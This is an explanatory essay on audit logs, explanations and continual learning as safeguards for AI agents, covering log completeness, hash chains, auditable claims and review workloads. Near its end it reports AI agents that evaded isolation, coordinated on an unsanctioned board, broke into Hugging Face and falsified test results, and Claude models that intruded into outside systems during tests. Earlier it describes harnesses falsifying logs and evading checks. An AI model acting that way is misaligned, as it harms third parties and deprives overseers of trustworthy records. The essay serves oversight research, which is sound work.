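# Transparency, auditability and continuous learning as safety features of large AI systems: what they guarantee and what they do not

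## Why logs, explanations and continual learning are proposed as safeguards

Researchers, companies and lawmakers propose transparency, auditability and continual learning as safeguards for large AI systems, such as chatbots and software agents that act on a user's behalf. A system is transparent when information is available about its inner workings, its reasons, its records or its maker's practices. It is auditable when someone other than its operator can check claims about it. These checks usually rely on an audit log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, what it did and what it had permission to do. Continual learning, sometimes called continuous learning, is learning after release, through either changes to the model or memories that the system keeps.

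Developers build large AI systems without writing down how they should behave, so nobody can look up afterwards why a system behaved as it did. Logs, explanations and continual learning are all attempts to address this problem.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A large AI model is a neural network, a calculation that runs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer, multiplies each by its own weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). A large model has billions of these weights w. Programmers write the training procedure but don't choose the weights, which start at arbitrary values and change during training. The model makes a prediction, such as the next word in a text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would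 have reduced it. All of the model's abilities come from repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build large AI systems in stages. They first pre-train a model on a huge and varied collection of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on selected examples, or reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, and alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at a given moment. To turn a checkpoint into a product, a company adds other software, such as filters for harmful content, web access or tools that let the model operate a computer.

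Training changes a model's weights, but using the model ordinarily does not. When somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the network processes the request and produces an answer while its weights stay the same. Engineers call such a model frozen. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this is also output and does not change the weights. A chatbot that appears to remember last week's conversation may be receiving stored notes along with the new question. The weights change when the developer trains the model again and releases the new version.

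Unlike a model's weights, an ordinary program contains rules that people can read. For example, a string in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A programmer would write a rule to remember the opening mark and print the same one at the end, and a colleague could read that rule and predict what it does. A model learns to do this from examples, and its rule exists only as a pattern among the weights.

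In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues describe how they found this pattern. They trained models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, then removed everything the task did not need, which left a tiny circuit. Two neurons in an early layer turn the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. A later step locates the mark, skipping the words in between, and copies its type to the end. The circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail.

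That is an unusually clear view of a learned rule, and getting it required a special kind of model and a very simple behaviour. In a normal network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on the same work, reports that growing such models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable is still difficult.

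### From transparent methods to traceable decisions

People worried about unreadable programs long before large models existed. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that control would stay in human hands. Luke Muehlhauser collected this and many similar statements in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He summarised what he took to be a common view. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can gain some confidence in a system by testing it. White-box access, the ability to inspect and experiment on the weights and internal activity, allows further checks if the inspector can understand them. The most powerful methods, including neural networks, tended to be the hardest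 to understand, while rule systems and decision trees were easier to follow but usually predicted less well.

Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones easier to understand. He was not sure the distinction would still apply to larger systems. He noted that a logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but that it is much less obvious whether this is true with 100,000 of each. In any case, the industry built its largest systems from neural networks.

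Four years later the British roboticist Alan Winfield approached the problem from safety engineering in *Autonomous Systems and Safety*. He observed that aircraft autopilots do not learn, because certification assumes that the certified system will never change. Anything it learned afterwards would invalidate the certificate. A reader objected that a manufacturer could collect data in the field, train on it offline, then freeze, test and release the result. Winfield accepted that this dealt with the learning problem, though it did not make neural networks any less opaque.

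In response to this opacity, Winfield (2017), in *The infrastructure of life 2*, proposed that "it should always be possible to find out why" an autonomous system made a particular decision. He added that different people would need different kinds of information. An elderly person using a care robot should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer they can understand. A certification agency needs technical details and test results, and an accident investigator needs data from something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Lawyers and expert witnesses need material for their evidence, and the wider public needs an accessible account of how the technology works. Winfield thought it should be illegal to operate such a system without a recorder.

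### Four meanings of transparency

These audiences would receive information that has little in common except the name "transparency". The word covers at least four kinds of information, and arguments about AI safety often switch between them.

Transparency of the weights means that outsiders can obtain the model's numerical parameters, which developers of open-weight models publish online. Transparency of a decision means that a person can learn why the system produced a particular output, which is what the care robot's owner is asking for. Transparency of the record means access to an account of what the system received and did, which is what the accident investigator wants. Transparency of the organisation means that a company discloses which tests it ran, what it found, which incidents it has had and what it has promised to do about them. California's SB 53, a law on safety frameworks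 and incident reporting, is mainly about this last kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

A system can have any one of open weights, usage logs, explanations and safety reports without the others. A company that publishes its model's weights usually has no log of how other people use their copies. A bank may keep a complete record of a loan application without knowing why the model rejected it. A developer can publish long safety reports about a model whose weights no outsider has examined.

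### The Singapore Consensus and the EU AI Act

More recent writers include auditability in the definition of an acceptable system, rather than treating it as a useful extra. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, define a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus applies the idea to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. It came out of a May 2026 conference with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and a companion document sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers must build logs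 that record inputs, each tool call and its settings, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The business that deploys the agent must protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep the audit trail coherent.

Two related principles cover the other proposals. Legibility means that people should be able to understand an agent's actions as well as reconstruct them. Runtime assurance means that an agent that accumulates memories should keep the properties it had when it passed its tests, so under this principle learning after release appears mostly as a hazard.

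The case for continual learning as a safeguard comes more from ordinary practice. Developers collect feedback and performance data from real use and correct the problems they find, often through further training. The *International AI Safety Report* treats this work as the last stage of development. On this view, the most useful evidence about faults starts to arrive at release, and a system that never changed could not benefit from it.

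The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes parts of these proposals law. Article 12 requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, another article gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and other provisions cover systems that go on learning. The logging and learning provisions do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until August 2028. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments.

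| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency rules of Article 50; enforcement of the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
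| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the fields that Annex III lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

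### Four strengths of assurance

Advocates of these measures often speak of guaranteeing safety, and the word can stand for very different degrees of confidence.

The strongest assurance comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. They have done this for some or all of the software in flight controls, pacemakers and compilers, as Muehlhauser's post for MIRI recounts. But a proof is only as good as the specification. The computer scientist John Fox pointed out in 1993 that whoever writes the specification has to foresee the conditions and hazards the system will meet.

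Statistical testing can bound a system's failure rate. If a system passes n independent test cases without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests. This bound applies only to the version of the system that was tested and to cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. AI developers' own safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk that aviation and nuclear power set.

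Deterrence works on people and companies by changing what they expect to happen if they misbehave. The amended AI Act calls for penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission's AI Office can fine operators within its remit for giving it incorrect or misleading information. Even a log that is rarely read may deter an employee from misusing a system, as long as the employee thinks someone might read it.

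Reconstructing what happened after harm has occurred is the weakest of the four, at least for the person already hurt. A flight recorder lets investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, so that compensation goes to the right people and the next aircraft is safer, but it does not prevent the crash it records.

### The three arguments

Logs, explanations and continual learning can each supply some of these, and their supporters usually hope for more than reconstruction. They want the measure to stop harm. Put as an argument for that conclusion, the proposal for logs has four premises:

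- **L1.** The log records every consequential action.
- **L2.** The record is true and complete.
- **L3.** Someone reads it in time.
- **L4.** The reader recognises a fault.

If all four premises hold, people catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious damage. L1 concerns what engineers set the log up to capture, and L2 concerns whether the resulting log is reliable. L2 requires both integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them, and completeness, meaning that the log contains every event it should. An investigator who only wants to reconstruct an accident doesn't need L3, since they can read the log months later, but still needs the other three premises.

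The argument for explanations starts from the system's own account of its behaviour:

- **E1.** The system can give a reason for what it did.
- **E2.** That reason is what in fact produced the act.
- **E3.** People understand it.
- **E4.** A bad reason would show.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it satisfies E2, rather than merely sounding plausible. Suppose a model turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The argument holds only if the explanation mentions the postcode and a loan officer who reads it sees that something is wrong.

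For continual learning the premises describe a repair:

- **C1.** The developer notices the fault.
- **C2.** The learning signal tracks what people want.
- **C3.** The update removes the fault.
- **C4.** The update changes nothing else that matters.

The learning signal is the information used to update the system, such as users' ratings, rewards or corrected examples. If C1 to C4 hold for every update, the system gets safer the longer people use it.

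Each argument's conclusion depends on all its premises, so moderate doubts about individual premises add up quickly. If each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The arguments also depend on one another. Developers often notice faults by reading logs, so C1 may depend on L1 to L4. And after an update to the weights that satisfies C3, the model in service is no longer the one whose logs and explanations an auditor checked.

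## What an audit log can and cannot prove

Two of the four premises in the argument for logs concern the log itself. L1 is that the log records every consequential action, and L2 is that the record is true and complete. Whether these premises are correct depends largely on who writes the log. A language model can only send an email or query a database by producing text that requests a tool call. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. In most agents, the harness also writes the log.

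### What an agent's log should hold

Suppose a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to work out what an investigator would need. An entry showing only that the agent called the database at 10:02 would not let the investigator reconstruct what happened, because it omits the query and the data that came back. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary details that each entry contains.

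They also prove that if a rule depends on information the log has no field for, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a log without a field for approvals cannot show that a person approved an email.

An audit log also needs to record failed attempts. The agent in the example may have first tried to send a different email, been blocked by a policy check, changed the wording and obtained a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the email that went out, an investigator cannot tell it from a routine message. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate steps.

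*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists further fields from compliance guidance, including who authorised the action, how sensitive the data was and the outcome of any policy check. The guidance also recommends writing each entry when the event happens, since a record pieced together at the end of a job is easier to get wrong.

| What the log holds | What an investigator can find out |
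|---|---|
| The user's request, and any documents or web pages the agent read | Whether the agent was following its user or instructions that someone planted in a document |
| Each tool call with all its arguments | Which file the agent sent, and to which address |
| Permissions, approvals and policy checks | Who allowed the action, and under which rule |
| Results, errors, blocked attempts and retries | Whether the action succeeded, and whether it got around an earlier refusal |
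| Versions of the model, the tools and the rules | Which system was running at the time |
| The time, and an identifier that other systems also record | Which entries in other logs describe the same event |

The version fields are easy to overlook. A provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an investigator who lacks the version may examine the wrong model.

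### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act's rule on logging, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, is much less specific. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to helping the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

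Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a face in a crowd, have a minimum list of what their logs must contain. They must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems, such as those that screen job applications, must decide which events are relevant.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, sets the same minimum for providers.

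Two technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers the capabilities a logging system needs and a model for organising the information. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, contains requirements and guidance for companies that put AI systems on the market. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a text. The enquiry closed on 27 July, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). Both standards were still drafts in late September, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026). The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN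 18229-1*), which would leave companies about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

Even a detailed log of system events may not record enough to satisfy the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, for instance over who was responsible for a task or whether anyone really exercised oversight. A log might show that a recruiter confirmed an applicant's rejection, but not that the recruiter thought a colleague had already reviewed the case. The paper concludes that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work.

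### How a hash chain protects a log

Engineers have a well-established way to reveal changes to a log after the fact. It uses a hash function H, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that give the same one. In a hash chain, the software stores each entry eᵢ together with a hash that depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

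hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Take an agent that does three things:

- e₁: opens a folder of contracts
- e₂: emails a contract to a journalist
- e₃: closes the folder

Starting from an agreed value h₀, the software computes h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), then h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), then h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Suppose somebody later changes "journalist" to "lawyer" in the second entry, turning e₂ into e₂′. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets h₂′ = H(h₁, e₂′), which differs from the stored h₂, and so detects the edit. If the forger also replaces the stored h₂ with h₂′, the auditor finds a mismatch at the next entry, because H(h₂′, e₃) differs from the stored h₃.

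An operator who controls the whole log can solve this by recomputing the remaining hashes. It computes h₃′ = H(h₂′, e₃) and stores that as well, after which every link in the chain is correct. A computer can do this for a log with millions of entries in very little time. Digital signatures don't prevent it if the operator holds the signing key, because the operator can sign the new version too.

The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that an outsider holds. If a regulator received h₃ before the edit, the rebuilt chain will end in a different hash, which reveals the forgery. The regulator does not have to see the log until there is a dispute. A checkpoint only protects the entries that came before it, so an operator who sends one every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of entries made since the last one.

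Now suppose the harness never logged the email. The log contains e₁ and e₃, with h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) and h₂ = H(h₁, e₃). Every link is correct, and the regulator's checkpoint matches because the operator computed it from the same incomplete log. This log is identical to that of an agent that opened the folder, sent nothing and closed it again. A hash chain with outside checkpoints can therefore show that entries have not been changed since they were checkpointed, but not that every event was recorded.

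The newest entries can also be lost without anyone noticing, because no later hash depends on them. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain missing its last entries still passes verification. An outside checkpoint reveals the loss only if it was made after those entries were written.

### Missing and invented entries

A hash chain also does not detect entries that were false when written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an AI coding assistant, and making the harness falsify the record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

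Logs can also omit events without any deception. The same researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, without modifying it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies in this way, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Everything in the resulting records is true, and an investigator reading one would have no reason to suspect a gap. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

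Outages are another cause of gaps in the log. Logging depends on databases and networks that may fail, and *No Decision Without a Record* observes that completeness is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress. Several published designs "fail open", meaning that the agent keeps acting when the log is unavailable. A fail-closed design holds back each action until the software has stored a record of it. The log has fewer gaps, but the agent stops working whenever the log does.

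Some logging tools deliberately do not guarantee completeness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that makes changes to recorded events detectable, and calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" because the system cannot ensure that every event reaches the recorder. This limit is reasonable, but a buyer who hears that a log is tamper-evident may wrongly assume that it is also complete.

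### Comparing the log with an outside record

A log doesn't show what is missing from it, so checking its completeness requires a second source. Dai and colleagues built one by placing their own recorder at the two points a harness cannot avoid. At one point it logs all traffic between the harness and the model, and at the other it logs every program the harness starts and every file it changes. The recorder runs outside the harness, which cannot access the recorder's logs. Software then compares the two sets of logs. Anything found only in the recorder's logs was omitted from the harness's, and anything found only in the harness's logs was invented or rewritten.

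This comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash check. In a harder test, the researchers fixed every rule of the comparison before the runs began and used a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

They also tested a harness that falsified the record for both the model and the log. It changed the output of a failing software test to "passed" before the output reached either one, so the log of model traffic could not reveal the change. But the outside recorder had stored the number that every program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. That number revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

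An attacking model that knew the rules got 35 out of 35 fabrications past the original check by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter version, which counts each genuine sentence only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round.

The evidence so far is limited to coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on five harnesses. The method also assumes that the operator does not tamper with the outside record. Dai and colleagues found that the record can be checked against the model provider's own copies of the calls it receives. They retrieved 708 copies, and all of them matched the record exactly. This check would not be available if the operator ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

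### Turning a promise into a claim that records can settle

Even with good records, an auditor needs to know what to check them against. Companies make claims such as "our agent is safe" or "a person approves every external email", and it is often unclear which records would prove them wrong. Zhao and colleagues propose that a claim is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict:

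- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies neither the criteria for judging it nor the evidence needed. The practice of specifying both is adapted from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. Setting the test in advance also stops a company from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the records.

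An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that a system followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported only if the records show that every such action complied and there is evidence that none is missing from them. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### The case of the external emails

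Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case written for teaching. A firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. An auditor can check a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a formal permission that names the recipient and contains the hash of the attachment. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

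The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records the deliveries. The paper then varies the evidence available to the auditor.

In State A, only the configuration settings are available. They show that the agent is allowed to email any address and that the firm has set up an approval step. They don't record what the agent sent in March, so the claim can't be confirmed or refuted.

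In State B, three records match for one email. The agent's log lists a grant, the server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. This email complied with P-7. To support the whole claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery the same way.

**State C** is a confirmation without a grant. On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under a user's account, but no grant. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, the absence of a grant means that the email broke the policy, and this one email contradicts the claim for all of March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, which a click in the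 agent's own window does not provide.

**State D: a lost log.** The agent's log contains no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Somebody may have approved a grant whose record was lost. The auditor cannot determine whether the email complied, but can still report the loss as a record-keeping failure.

In **State E**, the hash chain and signature on the agent's log both pass verification, but the log contains three emails and the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To tell which happened, the auditor would need another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

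### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot soundly support a claim like this one unless three conditions hold. The proofs all use the same idea.

The evidence must first include independent coverage, typically a record of the agent's actions that is kept by neither the agent nor the team running it. In March, the agent might send only emails a and b, both with valid grants, or it might also send c without a grant and leave c out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable" even when the agent sent only a and b.

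Authorization has to be bound to the arguments of the action, such as the recipient and the file. If the independent records show only that someone approved an email, they don't establish which email that person approved. Current guidance does not ensure this binding. A draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for audit records, including the requested action but not its arguments.

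Finally, the auditor has to establish completeness separately from integrity, because the log's signatures and checkpoints cover only recorded actions and cannot rule out that the agent took others.

Requiring a person to approve every action individually may not be the safest policy, because people who approve too many requests may start to trust the system automatically. A single approval for a well-defined batch of actions is just as easy to check as separate approvals.

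These results rest on a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents any, and the independent systems are always accurate. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can easily invent entries, though a firm would have little reason to invent an email that breaks its own policy. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway does not help if the agent can send email some other way. The method has not yet been tested on real records.

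### How far current agents are from this

Published surveys suggest that most agents would not meet these conditions, but the most quoted figures count security problems in code instead. Nian and colleagues report an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and the coding agent OpenHands. The scanner read the code without running it and found 617 security problems, 269 of which it classed as critical. Almost two thirds of the 617 involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model, which could allow an attacker to steal data or run commands.

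The paper describes these as security measurements, not direct measures of auditability. It argues that security comes first because a system whose tools accept unchecked input cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible, but the scan did not count missing log entries or compare any log with what an agent had done. A project could have many of these weaknesses and still record every tool call in full, or be secure and record nothing. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category, and several of the projects are research software, so the results are weak evidence about commercial agents.

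Dai and colleagues studied logging more directly, checking the code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the frameworks keeps one. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep a log that their own software writes. A language model made these judgements and supported each with quotations from the code. A second model from another company also found no framework that met the standard. No person rechecked this particular result, but it bears on L2 far more closely than a count of security flaws does.

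Checking and recording tool calls adds little delay, so speed is not a good reason to leave these gaps. Nian and colleagues also describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's policies and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis can only record the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can reach outside systems another way would still need a separate check.

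### What a complete log leaves out

Even if a log recorded every consequential action and every entry were true, it would omit the computation inside the model, and so would not show why a bank's model rejected a loan. The operator could also store the numbers from that computation, or save the model so that an investigator can run it again, but nobody can work out the reason from most of those numbers. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, it is reliable evidence that the model produced that text, but it does not establish that the text is true.

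A log can show that somebody clicked "approve" at 10:02:11 under a certain account, but not what they were thinking. They may have read the attachment carefully, or may have been approving requests all morning without looking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

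Some rules are too vague to check conclusively from any log. A computer can use a log to check whether an approval came before an email, but checking whether the email "discloses no identifying information" is harder. Even if the log contains the full text, two careful readers may disagree about whether a job title and a home town identify someone. The company can replace the vague rule with a precise one, such as a ban on sending names and dates of birth, but the auditor is then checking a narrower promise than the one the company made.

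Complete logs also create a privacy risk for the people whose data they contain. If an agent handles medical letters or customer complaints, the log would hold a second copy of them all, which investigators, and possibly thieves, could search. The usual reply is that operators can restrict access. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry by default and lets the operator disclose entries one at a time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an independent record should keep only the fields needed to apply the decision rule. In their email case, the gateway has to record the recipient and the attachment's hash but can discard the attachment.

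This works well when the auditor knows in advance which claim to check. It works less well after an unexpected accident, when investigators don't yet know which details matter and may need contents that the operator discarded to protect people's privacy.

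## Who reads the records: incident investigations and outside audits

A complete and truthful log prevents nothing until somebody reads it, so the argument for logs depends on two further premises, that someone reads the log in time (L3) and that the reader recognises a fault (L4). Both are harder to satisfy because large AI companies keep records of millions of runs (a run is one attempt by a system at a task), and very few of these contain anything serious.

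### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a month, and 1 run in 1,000 is faulty. A reviewer flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound runs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All runs | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 flags are right, or about 1.6%. In general, let p be the share of runs that are faulty, s the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags, and f the share of sound runs that the reviewer flags. The share of flags that are right is then

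sp / (sp + f(1 − p)) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

The figure is low because sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of sound runs produces far more false alarms than there are faults. Catching every faulty run would raise the figure only to 2.0%. For half the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to cut the share of sound runs flagged to 0.08%.

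If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, 50,750 flags take about 8,500 hours, which is full-time work for 56 people every month. They would dismiss about 62 false alarms for every real fault they found, and still no one would read the 200 faulty runs that the reviewer never flagged.

Adding a second round of review reduces false alarms but lets more faulty runs through. If another reviewer with the same error rates rechecks every flag, about 20% of the runs that both reviewers flag are faulty, but the two rounds together catch only 64% of the faulty runs. A third round raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to 51%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they are copies of the same AI model.

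A developer who only wants to know whether a system has a certain fault can read a random sample of its runs. If the fault occurs in 1 run in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it, by the 3/n bound for statistical tests. Sampling can therefore reveal recurring faults, provided the reader recognises them, but it will rarely stop a single run that does serious damage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

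In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and it let outsiders study them. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators could trace which agents gave work to which others, and could read the agents' reasons for joining an attack they recognised was outside their task.

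The investigators also checked one record against another, much as Dai and colleagues did with their outside recorder. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, and about 7% contained results that agents had falsified. Every falsification they found was a small and obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

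The investigation came too late to prevent the break-in. Agents set up the message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation on 29 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

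Three people could not read all the transcripts themselves, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. The investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, so L4 depended here on a model whose reliability was in question.

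### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

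Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 850 working years to read the 9.2 million transcripts the first stage picked out. Ten minutes is optimistic, since each of the seven runs contained between 10 and 34 hours of activity. The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed.

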